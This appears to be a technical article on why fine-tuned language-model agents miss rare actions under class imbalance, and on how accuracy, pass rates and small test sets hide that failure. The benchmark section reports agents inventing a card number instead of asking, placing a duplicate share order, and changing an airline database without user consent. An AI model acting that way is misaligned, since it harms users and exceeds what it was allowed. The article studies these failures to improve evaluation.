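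The threshold is much harder to reach at ordinary settings. For a dataset the size of the search controller's, with several actions as rare as verify, the regularisation strength would have to exceed about 0.00095. In some of their other experiments, Hong and Ling used penalties with a geometric mean of about 0.00003, roughly 30 times weaker. They also show that the effect of imbalance fades as all classes grow by the same factor, provided the total regularisation stays the same. More data can therefore help even if each class's share doesn't change.

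Dang, Tran and colleagues (2024) derived a separate threshold for each class in networks whose feature vectors contain no negative numbers (*Neural Collapse for Cross-entropy Class-Imbalanced Learning with Unconstrained ReLU Features Model*). They also note that more frequent classes tend to get longer vectors. Longer vectors produce larger logits, so the network assigns a smaller region of inputs to the rare classes, even when no classes have merged.

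The cause seems to be the weight each class carries in the loss. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Collapse on Imbalanced Datasets and Open-Set Scenario*, prove that the even arrangement returns if the loss is averaged first within each class and then across classes, which is a form of class weighting. They also show that classes with no training examples all end up with the same vector. The loss therefore does not train the final layer to distinguish an action the teacher never took from other unused actions, even if the developer lists it.

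### Why the theory only partly fits a language model

The theory assumes that training can change the final layer. A controller that writes action names uses the language model's original output layer, which has a vector for every token in its vocabulary. Al-Maamari and colleagues trained small matrices that leave this layer fixed, so the output vectors for "verify" and "finish" can't merge, and only the feature vectors can change. A classifier version with a new seven-way final layer is closer to the theory.

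The image classifiers also trained for much longer than the search controllers, for hundreds or thousands of epochs instead of two. Minority collapse requires a fairly strong penalty, but Hugging Face's default settings for AdamW, which Al-Maamari and colleagues used, normally apply no weight decay.

The theory also lets each training example's feature vector vary freely, so it ignores overlap between similar inputs. Two situations that look alike to a real controller will have similar feature vectors, even if one calls for verify and the other for search. The theory therefore describes how imbalance can do harm when the inputs are perfectly distinguishable.

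Language models don't seem to reach neural collapse. Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, measured the feature vectors of 14 pretrained models, treating each next token as a class. In 13 of the models, 79 to 91 per cent of the variation was among positions with the same next token. Abrahao argues that the models need this variation to store context, which influences what comes next. But these models had to choose among a whole vocabulary, and fine-tuning a model to choose among seven actions could still make its feature vectors more uniform where it names an action.

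Minority collapse is also different from zero recall. Suppose "verify" and "ask the user" have merged, and in some situation each has a probability of 0.35 while "search" has 0.30. Both rare actions rank above "search", so if one of them is correct, choosing between them at random would be right half the time. Conversely, a model with only one rare action has no other rare action to merge it with, but it may still never choose that action.

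In Hong and Ling's solution, a model just above the merging threshold still distinguishes rare classes from common ones, but not from one another. With stronger regularisation, the feature vectors of the rare examples shrink to zero, and the model's output for them no longer depends on the input. A confusion matrix can help tell these outcomes apart. Merging would spread the verify examples among several rare actions, while a model that has lost the rare actions altogether would assign them to common ones.

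### Choosing a checkpoint by its validation loss

Developers usually save several versions of a model, called checkpoints, during training and keep the one that does best on validation data, which the model doesn't train on. Al-Maamari and colleagues saved a checkpoint after each of the two epochs and kept the one with the lowest validation loss. Their validation set contains 1,648 steps, and verify is the correct action in about 13 of them (0.8 per cent).

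An invented example shows how this rule can discard the better model for rare actions. Suppose that in those 13 cases, the first checkpoint gives verify an average probability of 2 per cent and the second gives it 40 per cent. The second checkpoint's total loss on the 13 decisions is then lower by about 39. This gain would be cancelled if the loss on each of the other 1,635 steps rose by only 0.024, which is about 0.0005 per token for outputs of 50 tokens. A second pass through the data could easily cause such a rise, for instance if the model starts memorising the wording of the teacher's search queries. The rule would then keep the first checkpoint, which almost never verifies.

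Models tend to learn rare action classes late, so a rule that stops training early is more likely to hurt them than common ones. Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss doesn't always favour the common actions, since a second epoch may improve every action. Developers also risk favouring common actions when they compare learning rates or other settings in short trial runs, because the setting that looks best after a few hundred updates may simply be the one with which the model learned the common actions fastest.

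Al-Maamari and colleagues instead kept the checkpoint with the highest macro-F1 for their classifiers, which gives the verify class a seventh of the weight. But with only 13 verify cases, the choice depends partly on chance. The AUROC for verify would be more stable, although small differences between checkpoints would still mean little.

### Training on common behaviours first

In one study, a model did better on rare answers when its training data left them out. Meng, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Tuning Language Models for Robust Prediction of Diverse User Behaviors*, used language models to predict which of 37 activities a phone user would do next, based on the previous 20. Sixteen activities, which the researchers call anchor behaviours, each made up more than 1 per cent of the data and together made up over 97 per cent. Their term for the other 21 is tail behaviours. Watching short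 videos made up 43.6 per cent of the data, and renting a car made up 0.016 per cent.

The experiment used Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion weights, fine-tuned with LoRA. The test set had the same number of cases for each activity, so the accuracy figures below are average recall across activities. The most common activities here are those above 5 per cent.

| Model | Most common activities | Tail activities |
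|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, no fine-tuning | 0.414 | 0.204 |
| GPT-4o, no fine-tuning | 0.458 | 0.325 |
| Llama, fine-tuned on everything | 0.518 | 0.291 |
| Llama, fine-tuned on anchor behaviours only | – | 0.39 |
| Llama, two-stage method (BehaviorLM) | 0.539 | 0.391 |

Fine-tuning on everything improved the model's accuracy on tail activities from 0.204 to 0.291, so it didn't destroy the model's existing knowledge. But the model fine-tuned only on anchor behaviours reached 0.39, even though a tail activity was never the answer in its training examples. Meng and colleagues suggest that it learned general patterns of behaviour from the common activities and used its pretrained knowledge to extend them to similar rare ones. For example, watching sports resembles watching videos.

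The result is surprising because a model that never sees a rare answer in training might be expected to learn that its share is zero. Part of the explanation may be that the prompt lists the activities to choose from, so the model can pick one that was never an answer in training. If the prompts in anchor-only training listed only the anchor activities, the model would never have learned to reject the others. This is a guess, and testing it would require comparing training runs with and without the tail activities in the list.

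BehaviorLM trains the model in two stages. The first uses the anchor behaviours, mixed with ordinary conversations between people and ChatGPT to preserve the model's general abilities. The second uses a small set with the same number of examples for every activity, chosen from cases where the first-stage model confused one anchor with another or one tail activity with another. About 20 examples per activity gave most of the benefit.

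Replacing the first stage, anchor-only training, with fine-tuning on everything lowered accuracy by 10.6 per cent on rare activities and by 2.8 per cent on the most common ones. The second stage seems to have contributed less to the rare activities, since the full method scored 0.391 on them and anchor-only training scored 0.39. Picking examples at random lowered accuracy on rare activities by 5.6 per cent. On a test with the natural proportions of activities, BehaviorLM did slightly better than fine-tuning on everything (0.626 against 0.614 for recall weighted by class size), so its gains on rare activities didn't make it worse on the common ones.

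The search controller may also be harmed by losing general knowledge. Fine-tuning reduced the accuracy of Granite 4.1 3B on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, from 65.5 to 55.2 per cent. If the model relied on that knowledge to recognise incomplete evidence, training on thousands of searches could weaken its ability to verify while teaching it to search. Mixing general conversations into the training data, as Meng and colleagues did, might limit this loss.

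It's uncertain whether anchor-only training would work for verify. A pretrained model can infer a lot about when people do an everyday activity from its name, whereas choosing verify requires a judgement about a particular set of documents. Granite 4.1 3B was also poor at choosing actions before fine-tuning. A direct test would be to train the controller without its 158 verify examples, keep verify on the list of available actions, and compare its recall and AUROC for verify with those of a controller trained on all the examples.

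## How accuracy, task success and small test sets hide the failure

The scores that developers usually check can make it hard to notice that a model misses a rare action. Accuracy gives the action almost no weight, and an agent that skips it may still complete its task. Recall on the action avoids both problems, but it is very uncertain when the test set contains only a few examples of it.

### What a missed action costs in an average

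The search controller's test set has 1,646 steps. The correct action is search in about 700 of them and verify in 17. A controller could choose search in all 17 verify cases and still get every other step right.

| Score | Perfect controller | Controller that never verifies | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1 | 0.990 | 1.0 |
| Weighted F1 | 1 | 0.985 | 1.5 |
| Macro-F1 | 1 | 0.855 | 14.5 |

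Verify counts for a seventh of macro-F1, so the fall in its F1 from 1 to 0 lowers macro-F1 by 14.3 points. The remaining 0.2 points come from search, which loses a little precision through the 17 wrong choices. The drop would be smaller for a real controller, because its F1 on verify would start below 1. If it started at 0.3, giving up verification would lower macro-F1 by about 4.3 points.

Accuracy can completely hide a model's failure on a rare action. If a controller goes from finding all 17 verify cases to finding none, but gets 17 more searches right, its accuracy stays the same. Al-Maamari and colleagues point out that small changes in rare actions can shift macro-F1 while barely affecting accuracy.

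Micro-F1 is another common average. It adds up the true positives, false positives and false negatives of all the classes and puts the totals into the F1 formula. If every case has one correct answer and the model gives one answer, each error is a false positive for the chosen class and a false negative for the correct one. With *N* cases and *E* errors, micro-F1 is therefore

$$\frac{2(N-E)}{2(N-E)+E+E} = \frac{N-E}{N}$$

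This is the accuracy, so micro-F1 gives a rare action just as little weight.

The two scores differ when a case can have several labels, but the common classes still dominate micro-F1. Bhat, Dehkharghani and Erdem (2026), in *Adapting Large Language Models via Multi-Task Learning*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B with LoRA on 3,394 Reddit posts about mental health. The model learned three tasks in sequence: naming the mental health problem, listing which of eight emotions the post expresses, and judging whether it is positive or negative. The version that learned mental health problems first had a micro-F1 of 0.4385 and a macro-F1 of 0.1950 on emotions. Its F1 was 0 on hopefulness, joy, calmness and disgust.

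Those four emotions account for only 10 of the 599 emotion labels in the test set. If the model had labeled them perfectly, its micro-F1 would have risen by 3 points and its macro-F1 by 50. Its published precision and recall imply that it still used those four labels 36 times and was wrong every time.

The version that learned emotions first did better, with a micro-F1 of 0.6052 and a macro-F1 of 0.3159. The counts in this table follow from its published scores.

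| Emotion | Posts with it | Times chosen | Correct | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness | 312 | 357 | 279 | 89% | 78% |
| Hopelessness | 187 | 345 | 175 | 94% | 51% |
| Fear | 68 | 61 | 24 | 35% | 39% |
| Anger | 22 | 101 | 13 | 59% | 13% |
| Hopefulness | 4 | 19 | 2 | 50% | 11% |
| Joy | 2 | 7 | 1 | 50% | 14% |
| Calmness | 2 | 95 | 1 | 50% | 1% |
| Disgust | 2 | 55 | 1 | 50% | 2% |

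The model's 50 per cent recall on calmness means it found one of the two cases, and it also raised 94 false alarms. Bhat and colleagues chose micro-F1 as their main measure because their classes were imbalanced, but they warn that it can mask failures on the smaller classes. They also publish the scores for each class, which makes it possible to work out these counts. They trained each version only once.

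Researchers use the name macro-F1 for two different formulas, as *Macro F1 and Macro F1* (2019) points out. One averages the F1 scores of the classes, which is the definition used so far. The other averages precision and recall separately over the classes, then takes the harmonic mean of the two averages. The two results can differ by as much as 0.5.

The choice of formula can change a conclusion. Al-Maamari and colleagues compared one seven-way controller with seven separate yes/no models, and the single controller had the higher average F1 (0.602 against 0.568). Applying the second formula to their published average precision and recall gives 0.609 for both approaches. That formula multiplies each class's precision by every class's recall, so high precision on some classes can make up for low recall on others. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) adds that the second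 formula's score doesn't break down into separate contributions from each class, so a developer can't work out how much verify lowers it.

### Comparison with a constant answer

A score means little unless the reader knows how a program that always gives the most common answer would score. Brabec and Machlica (2018), in *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems*, cite a review which found that 201 of 517 papers on imbalanced data still used accuracy. They also came across several papers whose proposed methods were less accurate than always giving the most common answer.

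In the emotion study's positive-or-negative task, 399 of the 425 test posts were negative, so always answering "negative" would give an accuracy of 0.939. Fine-tuning raised accuracy from 0.565 to 0.946 in the best version, which got only three more posts right than always answering "negative" would. It found 13 of the 26 positive posts. Another version, trained on all three tasks at once, found none of the positive posts and still had a weighted F1 of 0.823.

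An average can also hide failure on a common class. *StakeBench* (2026) tested whether 15 language models could predict if prediction-market traders would reverse, increase, decrease or hold their position after writing a comment. Ten of the models had usable recall on only one or two of the four actions. Holding was correct in 47.6 per cent of cases, yet average recall on it was 22.9 per cent.

### Choosing a prompt by its accuracy

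Developers also use these scores to choose between versions of a system, so a misleading score can lead them to keep the wrong one. Xu and Chen (2026), in *What Does a Harness Repair?*, studied automated prompt search, in which a program tests new prompts on labeled examples and keeps those that improve the score, without changing the model's weights. On a benchmark about ageing, two searches raised the accuracy of Qwen3-14B from 0.203 to 0.540 and 0.545, but the best constant answer scored 0.539. With the new prompts, the model answered yes to about 95 and 98 per cent of the yes/no questions about mortality.

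Xu and Chen then ran 60 searches with two smaller models to see whether the proportion of each answer in the search data affects recall. One task, CREAK, asks whether a claim is true, and the other asks how questions on the prediction market Manifold turned out. Each search had 300 labeled examples, split either equally between the two answers or 80:20. For the 80:20 searches that used accuracy, they also went back to the prompts each search had tried and picked the one with the best balanced accuracy, the average of the recalls on the two answers.

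The table gives average recall on the test data over five searches. In each pair, the first figure is for the answer that was rarer in the 80:20 data and the second is for the other answer.

| Task and model | 80:20, chosen by accuracy | 80:20, chosen by balanced accuracy | 50:50 search |
|---|---|---|---|
| CREAK, Qwen3-1.7B | 57.6 / 93.4 | 77.3 / 81.4 | 74.9 / 81.1 |
| CREAK, SmolLM3-3B | 68.5 / 93.4 | 80.4 / 88.6 | 83.4 / 85.8 |
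| Manifold, Qwen3-1.7B | 0.9 / 99.3 | 38.6 / 66.9 | 19.2 / 83.8 |
| Manifold, SmolLM3-3B | 1.9 / 98.5 | 12.7 / 89.0 | 13.6 / 89.1 |

The first row shows how accuracy produces this result. On data with an 80:20 split, a prompt with recalls of 57.6 per cent on the rare class and 93.4 per cent on the common class is right 86.2 per cent of the time. A prompt with recalls of 74.9 and 81.1 per cent is right 79.9 per cent of the time. The first prompt therefore has higher accuracy, although it misses more of the rare cases. The second has higher balanced accuracy, at 78.0 per cent against 75.5.

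On CREAK, the searches had already found prompts with much better recall on the rarer answer, but choosing by accuracy discarded them. The Manifold results are weaker evidence because both models were close to guessing, with balanced accuracy between 50 and 53 per cent, so higher recall on one answer came mostly from giving that answer more often.

Xu and Chen treat all of these results as descriptive because they did not record fingerprints of the request texts before the first evaluation call, as their registered procedure required. The difference between the 50:50 and 80:20 searches has the same sign in all four rows, and the interval excludes zero in three. For the two methods meant to raise recall on the rarer answer (choosing by balanced accuracy and searching with a balanced objective), five of the eight intervals include zero. The study is relevant to choosing among prompts or checkpoints,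 but it didn't test fine-tuning.

### When the task succeeds without the action

Many developers judge an agent by whether it completes the task, which seems to avoid the problems of averaging over steps. *Calibration is the Bottleneck* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark for models that call software tools. That part has four categories of 200 conversations each. In two of them, the agent has everything it needs. In the missing-detail category, the user leaves out a required detail, so the agent should ask for it. In the missing-tool category, the benchmark removes a required tool for one turn, so the agent should say that it can't do that step. The benchmark supplies the missing detail or tool on the next turn.

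The benchmark's grader compares the state of the simulated software with a reference after each turn, and it skips turns where the reference contains no tool call. An agent that should have asked a question can instead call a tool with an invented card number. If the call changes nothing that matters, the agent recovers on the next turn and passes.

Zhao and colleagues compare the pass rate with a second figure, gold action recall, which is the share of conversations in which the model took the required kind of action at least once. If an agent could pass only by taking that action, every conversation that passed would also count towards the recall, and the pass rate could never be higher. When the pass rate is higher, some conversations must have passed without the action, and their share has a minimum:

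$$P(\text{passed without the action}) \ge P(\text{passed}) - P(\text{took the action})$$

xLAM-2-70b, a model trained specially for tool calling, had the highest overall pass rate of any model tested, 77.5 per cent. In the missing-tool category it passed 76.5 per cent of the conversations but declined in only 17.0 per cent. At least 59.5 per cent of the conversations, or 119 of 200, therefore passed although it never declined. In the missing-detail category the difference was 66 points, so at least 132 of 200 passed although it never asked.

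| Model | Overall pass rate | Missing tool: recall | Missing tool: pass rate | Missing detail: recall | Missing detail: pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xLAM-2-70b | 77.5 | 17.0 | 76.5 | 8.5 | 74.5 |
| Hammer-2.1-7B | 24.0 | 0.0 | 27.5 | 0.5 | 22.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 49.6 | 36.5 | 52.0 | 84.0 | 41.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.6 | 65.5 | 52.0 | 44.0 | 41.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 41.1 | 66.5 | 45.5 | 85.0 | 39.5 |

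Hammer-2.1-7B, another tool-calling specialist, never declined, and it asked a question in only one of 200 conversations, yet it passed about a quarter of each category. The two models at the bottom of the table recognised missing information far more often than xLAM-2-70b but had much lower pass rates. A developer choosing by pass rate alone would pick the model that almost never asks.

A recall above the pass rate points to a different failure, in which the model takes the required action but then goes wrong. Qwen3-32B asked for the missing detail in 84 per cent of conversations but passed only 41 per cent. Even when recall is above the pass rate, a model may pass some conversations without taking the required action. GPT-5.4's figures for the missing-tool category are consistent with it passing up to 34.5 per cent of the conversations without declining.

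The recall figures have weaknesses too. A program recognises tool calls by their syntax, but it recognises questions and refusals by looking for certain phrases. It could therefore miss an unusually worded refusal, which would make the gap look larger than it is. A reply that asks a question and also calls a tool counts as a tool call. Counting it as a question instead raised recall in the missing-detail category by 1.5 to 4.5 points for four models and did not change their order. The measure can also overstate recall, because the right action counts at any point in the conversation. When the researchers counted only the turn that called for it, xLAM-2-8b's recall on missing tools fell from 10.0 to 4.5 per cent.

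Zhao and colleagues also had two independent raters, both Claude Opus 4.7, label 200 conversations. The raters agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.92 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). xLAM-2-8b had called the missing tool in 72 of the 78 conversations where they checked for it. The audit supports the phrase-based counts, although two copies of the same model may share mistakes that a person would catch. The study shows that pass rates can hide missing actions, but it can't show that the actions were missing because they were rare, since it has no data on how often each one occurred in training.

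Recovering later may be good enough. If an unnecessary call only looks something up, and the user supplies the missing detail a moment later, the result is the same and the user hasn't had to answer an extra question. Zhao and colleagues accept that how much masking matters depends on how people use the agent. But a benchmark makes recovery unusually easy, because the missing detail always arrives on the next turn.

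Some actions also can't be undone. In one conversation about buying shares, xLAM-2-8b tried to place the order while the ordering tool was missing, then placed it again once the tool was back, creating a duplicate order. The written policy of another benchmark, τ²-bench, requires agents to get the user's explicit consent before changing a database, but the scoring doesn't check for consent. Qwen3-14B got consent for 28.8 per cent of its changes to an airline's database, yet 36.4 per cent of its changes were in runs that passed. A company that requires consent would count the unapproved changes as failures.

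A pass rate above the recall can also mean that the recall measure is too strict. On the τ²-bench airline tasks that required tool calls, xLAM-2-8b and Hammer-2.1-7B each had a recall of zero but passed 16 of 43. The reference solutions to those 16 tasks only looked up information, and the recall measure required the same calls with the same arguments. A developer who finds such a gap should read some of the conversations before deciding what it means.

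Raising recall can lower the pass rate. Zhao and colleagues tried retracting a model's first suspicious tool call and telling the model not to use a tool on that turn. This raised recall on missing tools by up to 36 points, but the pass rate fell in 11 of 12 comparisons. In the five open-weight models, at most half of these interventions happened on the turn where the model should have held back. The rest interrupted calls the task needed.

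In the search system of Al-Maamari and colleagues, task success also barely reflected the controller's behaviour. Replacing the original controller with the fine-tuned one raised the share of runs that recorded at least one fact supported by the documents from 1 to 62 per cent. The original model wrote the final answers in both cases, and the share that were exactly correct rose only from 75.3 to 76.6 per cent, which is within the margin of error.

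Three features of the test may explain this. Each question came with only 5 to 20 documents, the system wrote an answer even if the controller never finished, and the teacher had already answered every question correctly. A controller that never verified might score almost as well on this test, and the result would be weak evidence about performance on harder questions.

### How little 17 test cases can show

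Recall on verify measures the failure directly, but a test set with 17 verify cases gives a very uncertain estimate. If the cases are independent, a controller with true recall *r* has a $(1-r)^{17}$ chance of missing all 17. At a true recall of 10 per cent that chance is 17 per cent, so missing all of them would not be surprising.

The exact 95 per cent interval, also called the Clopper–Pearson interval, leaves out a value of *r* only if the observed result, or a more extreme one, would have a probability below 2.5 per cent. With no successes the lower end is 0, and the upper end solves

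$$(1-r)^{17} = 0.025, \qquad r = 1 - 0.025^{1/17} = 0.195$$

A controller that found none of the 17 cases could therefore have a true recall of up to about 19.5 per cent. If the developer wants only an upper limit, the one-sided 95 per cent limit is $1 - 0.05^{1/17}$, or 16.2 per cent.

The rule of three approximates the one-sided limit as about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and the logarithm of 1 − *r* is close to −*r* for small *r*. It gives 17.6 per cent for 17 cases and 1 per cent for 300. The email study had only two spam emails in its test, so a model that found neither could have had a true recall of up to 84 per cent by the exact interval.

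Missing every case is still evidence against a high recall. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, measures the weight of safety tests by how much more probable a result is under one hypothesis than under another. Missing all 17 cases is more than 30 times as probable at a true recall of 2 per cent as at 20 per cent, but only 1.4 times as probable at zero as at 2 per cent. The test can therefore show that a controller rarely verifies, but not that it never does.

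The number of cases in these formulas has to be the number of verify cases. *Bounded Loops* (2026), which tested a checking system for AI agents on deliberately altered programs, describes a mistake of this kind in an earlier version. The checker accepted none of the 209 defective programs, so the Wilson interval, another standard method, gives an upper limit of 1.8 per cent for its false acceptance rate. The earlier version used all 271 programs as the denominator, including 62 that were not defective, and reported 1.4 per cent. The same mistake would have a much larger effect for verify, where using all 1,646 test steps would lower the Wilson limit from 18 per cent to 0.2 per cent.

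The table shows how exact 95 per cent intervals narrow as the number of verify cases grows. The last column assumes that verify cases are as common as in the search controller's test set, which had 17 in 149 trajectories.

| Verify cases in the test | Highest plausible recall if the model finds none | Plausible recall if it finds half | Trajectories needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16.8% | 27–73% | about 175 |
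| 50 | 7.1% | 36–64% | about 440 |
| 100 | 3.6% | 40–60% | about 880 |
| 400 | 0.9% | 45–55% | about 3,500 |

For most purposes 100 cases would be a reasonable minimum, since they can separate a recall of 20 per cent from one of 50 per cent. Al-Maamari and colleagues obtained 1,490 usable trajectories from 5,000 attempts, so a natural test set with 100 verify cases would have used more than half of their data. A test set with 400 would have needed almost 12,000 attempts.

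Showing that a controller almost never misses a check takes far more test cases. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) and *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) both calculate that a test needs 2,995 independent cases with no errors to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the error rate is below one in a thousand.

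The test cases are often not independent. *Two Conformal Constructions* warns that documents by the same author, or from related prompts, can invalidate the calculation. In the search controller's test, several verify steps may come from the same question, and a controller that misses one is more likely to miss the others. The real uncertainty is then larger than the formulas give.

When two controllers are tested on the same cases, the comparison depends only on the cases where they differ. Suppose one controller finds five verify cases that the other misses, and misses none that the other finds. If the two were equally good, all five differences would favour the same controller with probability 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 6 per cent. Getting below the usual 5 per cent threshold takes six such cases, more than a third of the 17 verify cases.

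*Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026) reports a small class in a way that others could copy. Its detector sorted 659 texts into safe, suspicious and malicious, with a headline recall of 0.994 on malicious texts. The appendix reports that only six test texts were suspicious and that the detector found one of them, a recall of 0.167 with an interval from 0.030 to 0.564. It also reports that the detector labeled four of the other five malicious, which is a much less dangerous mistake than calling them safe.

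### Adding rare cases to the test set

Collecting enough rare cases from natural data takes a long time, so developers often enrich a test set by keeping every rare case and only a sample of the common ones. Recall remains valid because it depends only on the cases where the rare action was correct. Precision, and therefore F1, becomes too high because the test set has fewer common cases in which the model can raise a false alarm.

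Brabec and Machlica give a correction. If the rare class makes up a share $p_{test}$ of the test set and $p_{real}$ of real cases, then

$$\text{adjusted precision} = \frac{\frac{p_{real}}{p_{test}}\,TP}{\frac{p_{real}}{p_{test}}\,TP + \frac{1-p_{real}}{1-p_{test}}\,FP}$$

The two fractions weight each group to match its share of real steps. Suppose a test set contains 200 verify cases and 200 others, while verify is correct in 1.2 per cent of real steps. If the controller finds 120 of the verify cases and raises 10 false alarms, its recall is 60 per cent and its precision on the test set is 120/130, or 92 per cent. After weighting, the true positives count as 120 × 0.024 = 2.9 and the false positives as 10 × 1.976 = 19.8, so precision falls to 13 per cent and F1 falls from 0.73 to 0.21.

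Each false alarm in this example counts for as much as 82 correct verifications, so the estimate depends heavily on a few errors. The exact interval for 10 false alarms in 200 cases is 2.4 to 9.0 per cent, so the real precision could be anywhere from 7 to 23 per cent even if the recall of 60 per cent is exactly right. With 4,000 common cases and the same false alarm rate, the range would narrow to about 11 to 14 per cent. An enriched test set therefore still needs plenty of common cases. Those cases also have to be a random sample, because a developer who picks confusing ones will overestimate the false alarm rate.

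The same idea helps when a developer has logs from real use but can label only some of them. *Needle in a Haystack* (2020) describes a method for extremely rare classes that selects examples to label in batches, using the labels so far to choose the next batch. The chosen examples are not a fair sample, so each one needs a weight. *Sampling Bias Compensation for Robust Evaluation of Audio Classification Systems* (2026) gives the ideal weight as how common that kind of example is in real use, divided by how common it is among the labeled examples.

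Suppose a developer has 100,000 logged steps. The controller gave verify a probability of at least 5 per cent in 2,000 of them, and the developer labels all of these plus a random one in 20 of the remaining 98,000. The first group contains 300 verify cases, of which the controller chose verify in 200. The sample from the second group contains 10, all of which the controller missed. Each of those 10 stands for 20 steps, so there were about 500 verify cases, and recall is 200/500, or 40 per cent. Without this weighting, recall would appear to be 65 per cent. The estimate depends heavily on a few cases, because finding 5 in the sample instead of 10 would have raised it to 50 per cent. Labeling only the steps where the controller chose verify would leave out every missed case, so measured recall would always be 100 per cent.

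### What to report for a rare action

Most of this information fits into one row for each action. An invented row for verify might look like this, with the intervals calculated for a single training run:

| Action | Share in real use | Test cases | Found | Recall (95% interval) | Times chosen | Precision (95% interval) | Recall in five training runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| verify | 1.2% | 100 | 45 | 45% (35–55) | 150 | 30% (23–38) | 45, 38, 52, 41, 49 |

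The interval for recall depends on the number of verify cases, while the interval for precision depends on how often the model chose verify. If the model chose it only four times, its precision is very uncertain however large the test is. With the raw counts, readers can calculate either version of macro-F1 and adjust precision to how often the action occurs in their own system. The row should show whether the test set is natural or enriched and, if enriched, whether the precision is already adjusted. A confusion matrix shows which actions the model chose instead, and comparing the model's accuracy with that of the best constant answer shows how much of it the model had to learn.

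Several training runs are necessary because an interval from one run covers only the chance selection of test cases. The emotion study's intervals have this limit, as Bhat and colleagues acknowledge. In a pilot for their prompt searches, Xu and Chen found that recall on the rarer answer had a standard deviation of 9.8 points between searches for one model and 4.7 for the other, with the same data and settings apart from the random choices. Their formula for the variance of an average over *S* runs adds the two sources of uncertainty:

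$$V = \frac{s^2}{S} + V_{\text{cases}}$$

Here *s* is the standard deviation between runs, and $V_{\text{cases}}$ is the variance from the choice of test cases. With a standard deviation of 9.8 points and five runs, the first term contributes a standard error of 4.4 points. If the true recall is about 50 per cent, 17 test cases contribute a standard error of 12 points, and 100 cases contribute 5 points. More training runs reduce only the first term, so a developer with 17 verify cases will gain more by collecting more of them than by training the model again.

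## Changing the training data

When a model misses a rare action, a developer can change its training data. Oversampling repeats the rare examples, and undersampling discards some of the common ones. The developer can also look for new situations that call for the action, or have a language model write them. All four methods raise the action's training share, but they differ in how they affect its training count and the variety of situations the model sees.

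### Repeating, discarding and adding examples

The search controller's training set has 158 verify examples and 13,036 others. The table shows four ways to raise verify's share to about 10 per cent.

| Change | Verify examples | Other examples | Verify's share | Different verify situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 158 | 13,036 | 1.2% | 158 |
| Include each verify example ten times | 1,580 | 13,036 | 10.8% | 158 |
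| Discard 89 per cent of the others | 158 | 1,422 | 10.0% | 158 |
| Collect 1,422 new verify examples | 1,580 | 13,036 | 10.8% | up to 1,580 |
| Generate 1,422 synthetic ones | 1,580 | 13,036 | 10.8% | depends on the generator |

Oversampling makes the training signal steadier. With ten copies of each verify example, about 60 per cent of random batches of eight contain at least one, up from 9 per cent. But the copies add no new situations. Over two passes through the data, the model sees the same 158 inputs 20 times each, and it may learn accidental details of them. If many of the questions happen to be about films, it could learn to verify when a question is about films. Nowak, Figge and Häussler (2025) fine-tuned language models to judge app updates and product reviews, and report in *AI-Based Measurement of Innovation* that oversampling can help a model recognise under-represented categories.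 Oversampling is most likely to help when the examples already cover most forms of the category.

Undersampling is easy and shortens training, but it discards most of what the model could have learned about the other six actions. Discarding only searches wouldn't be enough, because even without any of the roughly 5,300 search examples, verify would make up only 2 per cent of the remaining data.

Collecting real examples is slow if the developer just runs the teacher on more questions. Al-Maamari and colleagues got about 190 verify steps from 5,000 attempts, so getting 1,422 more would take roughly 38,000 attempts. A developer can save time by choosing tasks that are likely to need a check, such as questions whose documents contradict each other. The model could then learn to verify whenever documents disagree, even if the disagreement doesn't affect the answer. To prevent this, the new data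 should also include contradictory documents where the right action is to search or finish.

### Discarding common examples: the threat reports

Wang and colleagues ran the clearest test of undersampling. After training on all 1,136 reports, their threat-level models answered "low" more than 90 per cent of the time. The researchers then kept all 111 "high" reports and a random 111 from each of the other two levels, discarding 71 per cent of the data. The table shows the results for models given the reports as structured text.

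| Model | Macro-F1 before fine-tuning | Macro-F1 after balanced fine-tuning | Accuracy after balanced fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.267 | 0.574 | 0.704 |
| Command-R+ (111B) | 0.313 | 0.554 | 0.698 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.277 | 0.520 | 0.675 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.213 | 0.501 | 0.669 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.059 | 0.409 | 0.504 |
| Always answering low | 0.271 | 0.271 | 0.683 |

The models stopped answering "low" to nearly everything, although the medium class had fewer than half as many examples as before. The gain from balancing alone is unknown because Wang and colleagues don't give the macro-F1 of the models trained on the full data. The difference between the two macro-F1 columns also includes the benefit of fine-tuning.

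The accuracy column shows the downside of balancing. Llama-3.3-70B, the best model, rated only about ten more of the 486 test reports correctly than a program that always answers "low". Since it must have recognised many medium and high reports, it must also have rated many low ones too high. Wang and colleagues consider the results too weak for practical use.

All five models had a lower macro-F1 when they received the same reports in JSON instead of text. The two Gemma models' published accuracies with JSON are too high to be consistent with their macro-F1 scores on this test set, so the text results are safer to rely on.

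### When there are too few examples to rebalance

Undersampling worked on the threat reports because 111 examples of the rarest class were enough to learn something from. Fukui, Harada and Nagatani studied what happens with fewer examples, using a total of 1,000 head CT reports. The task was to flag reports that called for action by a doctor. They lowered the share of positive reports in the training data from 14.4 per cent to 10, 5 and then 2 per cent.

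They compared an encoder with a decoder. The encoder, ModernBERT-ja, reads a whole text and outputs a label. The decoder, a Japanese version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, writes its answer one token at a time, like the other language models discussed here. At 14.4 per cent, the encoder reached an F1 of 0.870 and the fine-tuned decoder 0.853. With ten labeled examples in its prompt and no fine-tuning, the decoder reached 0.717.

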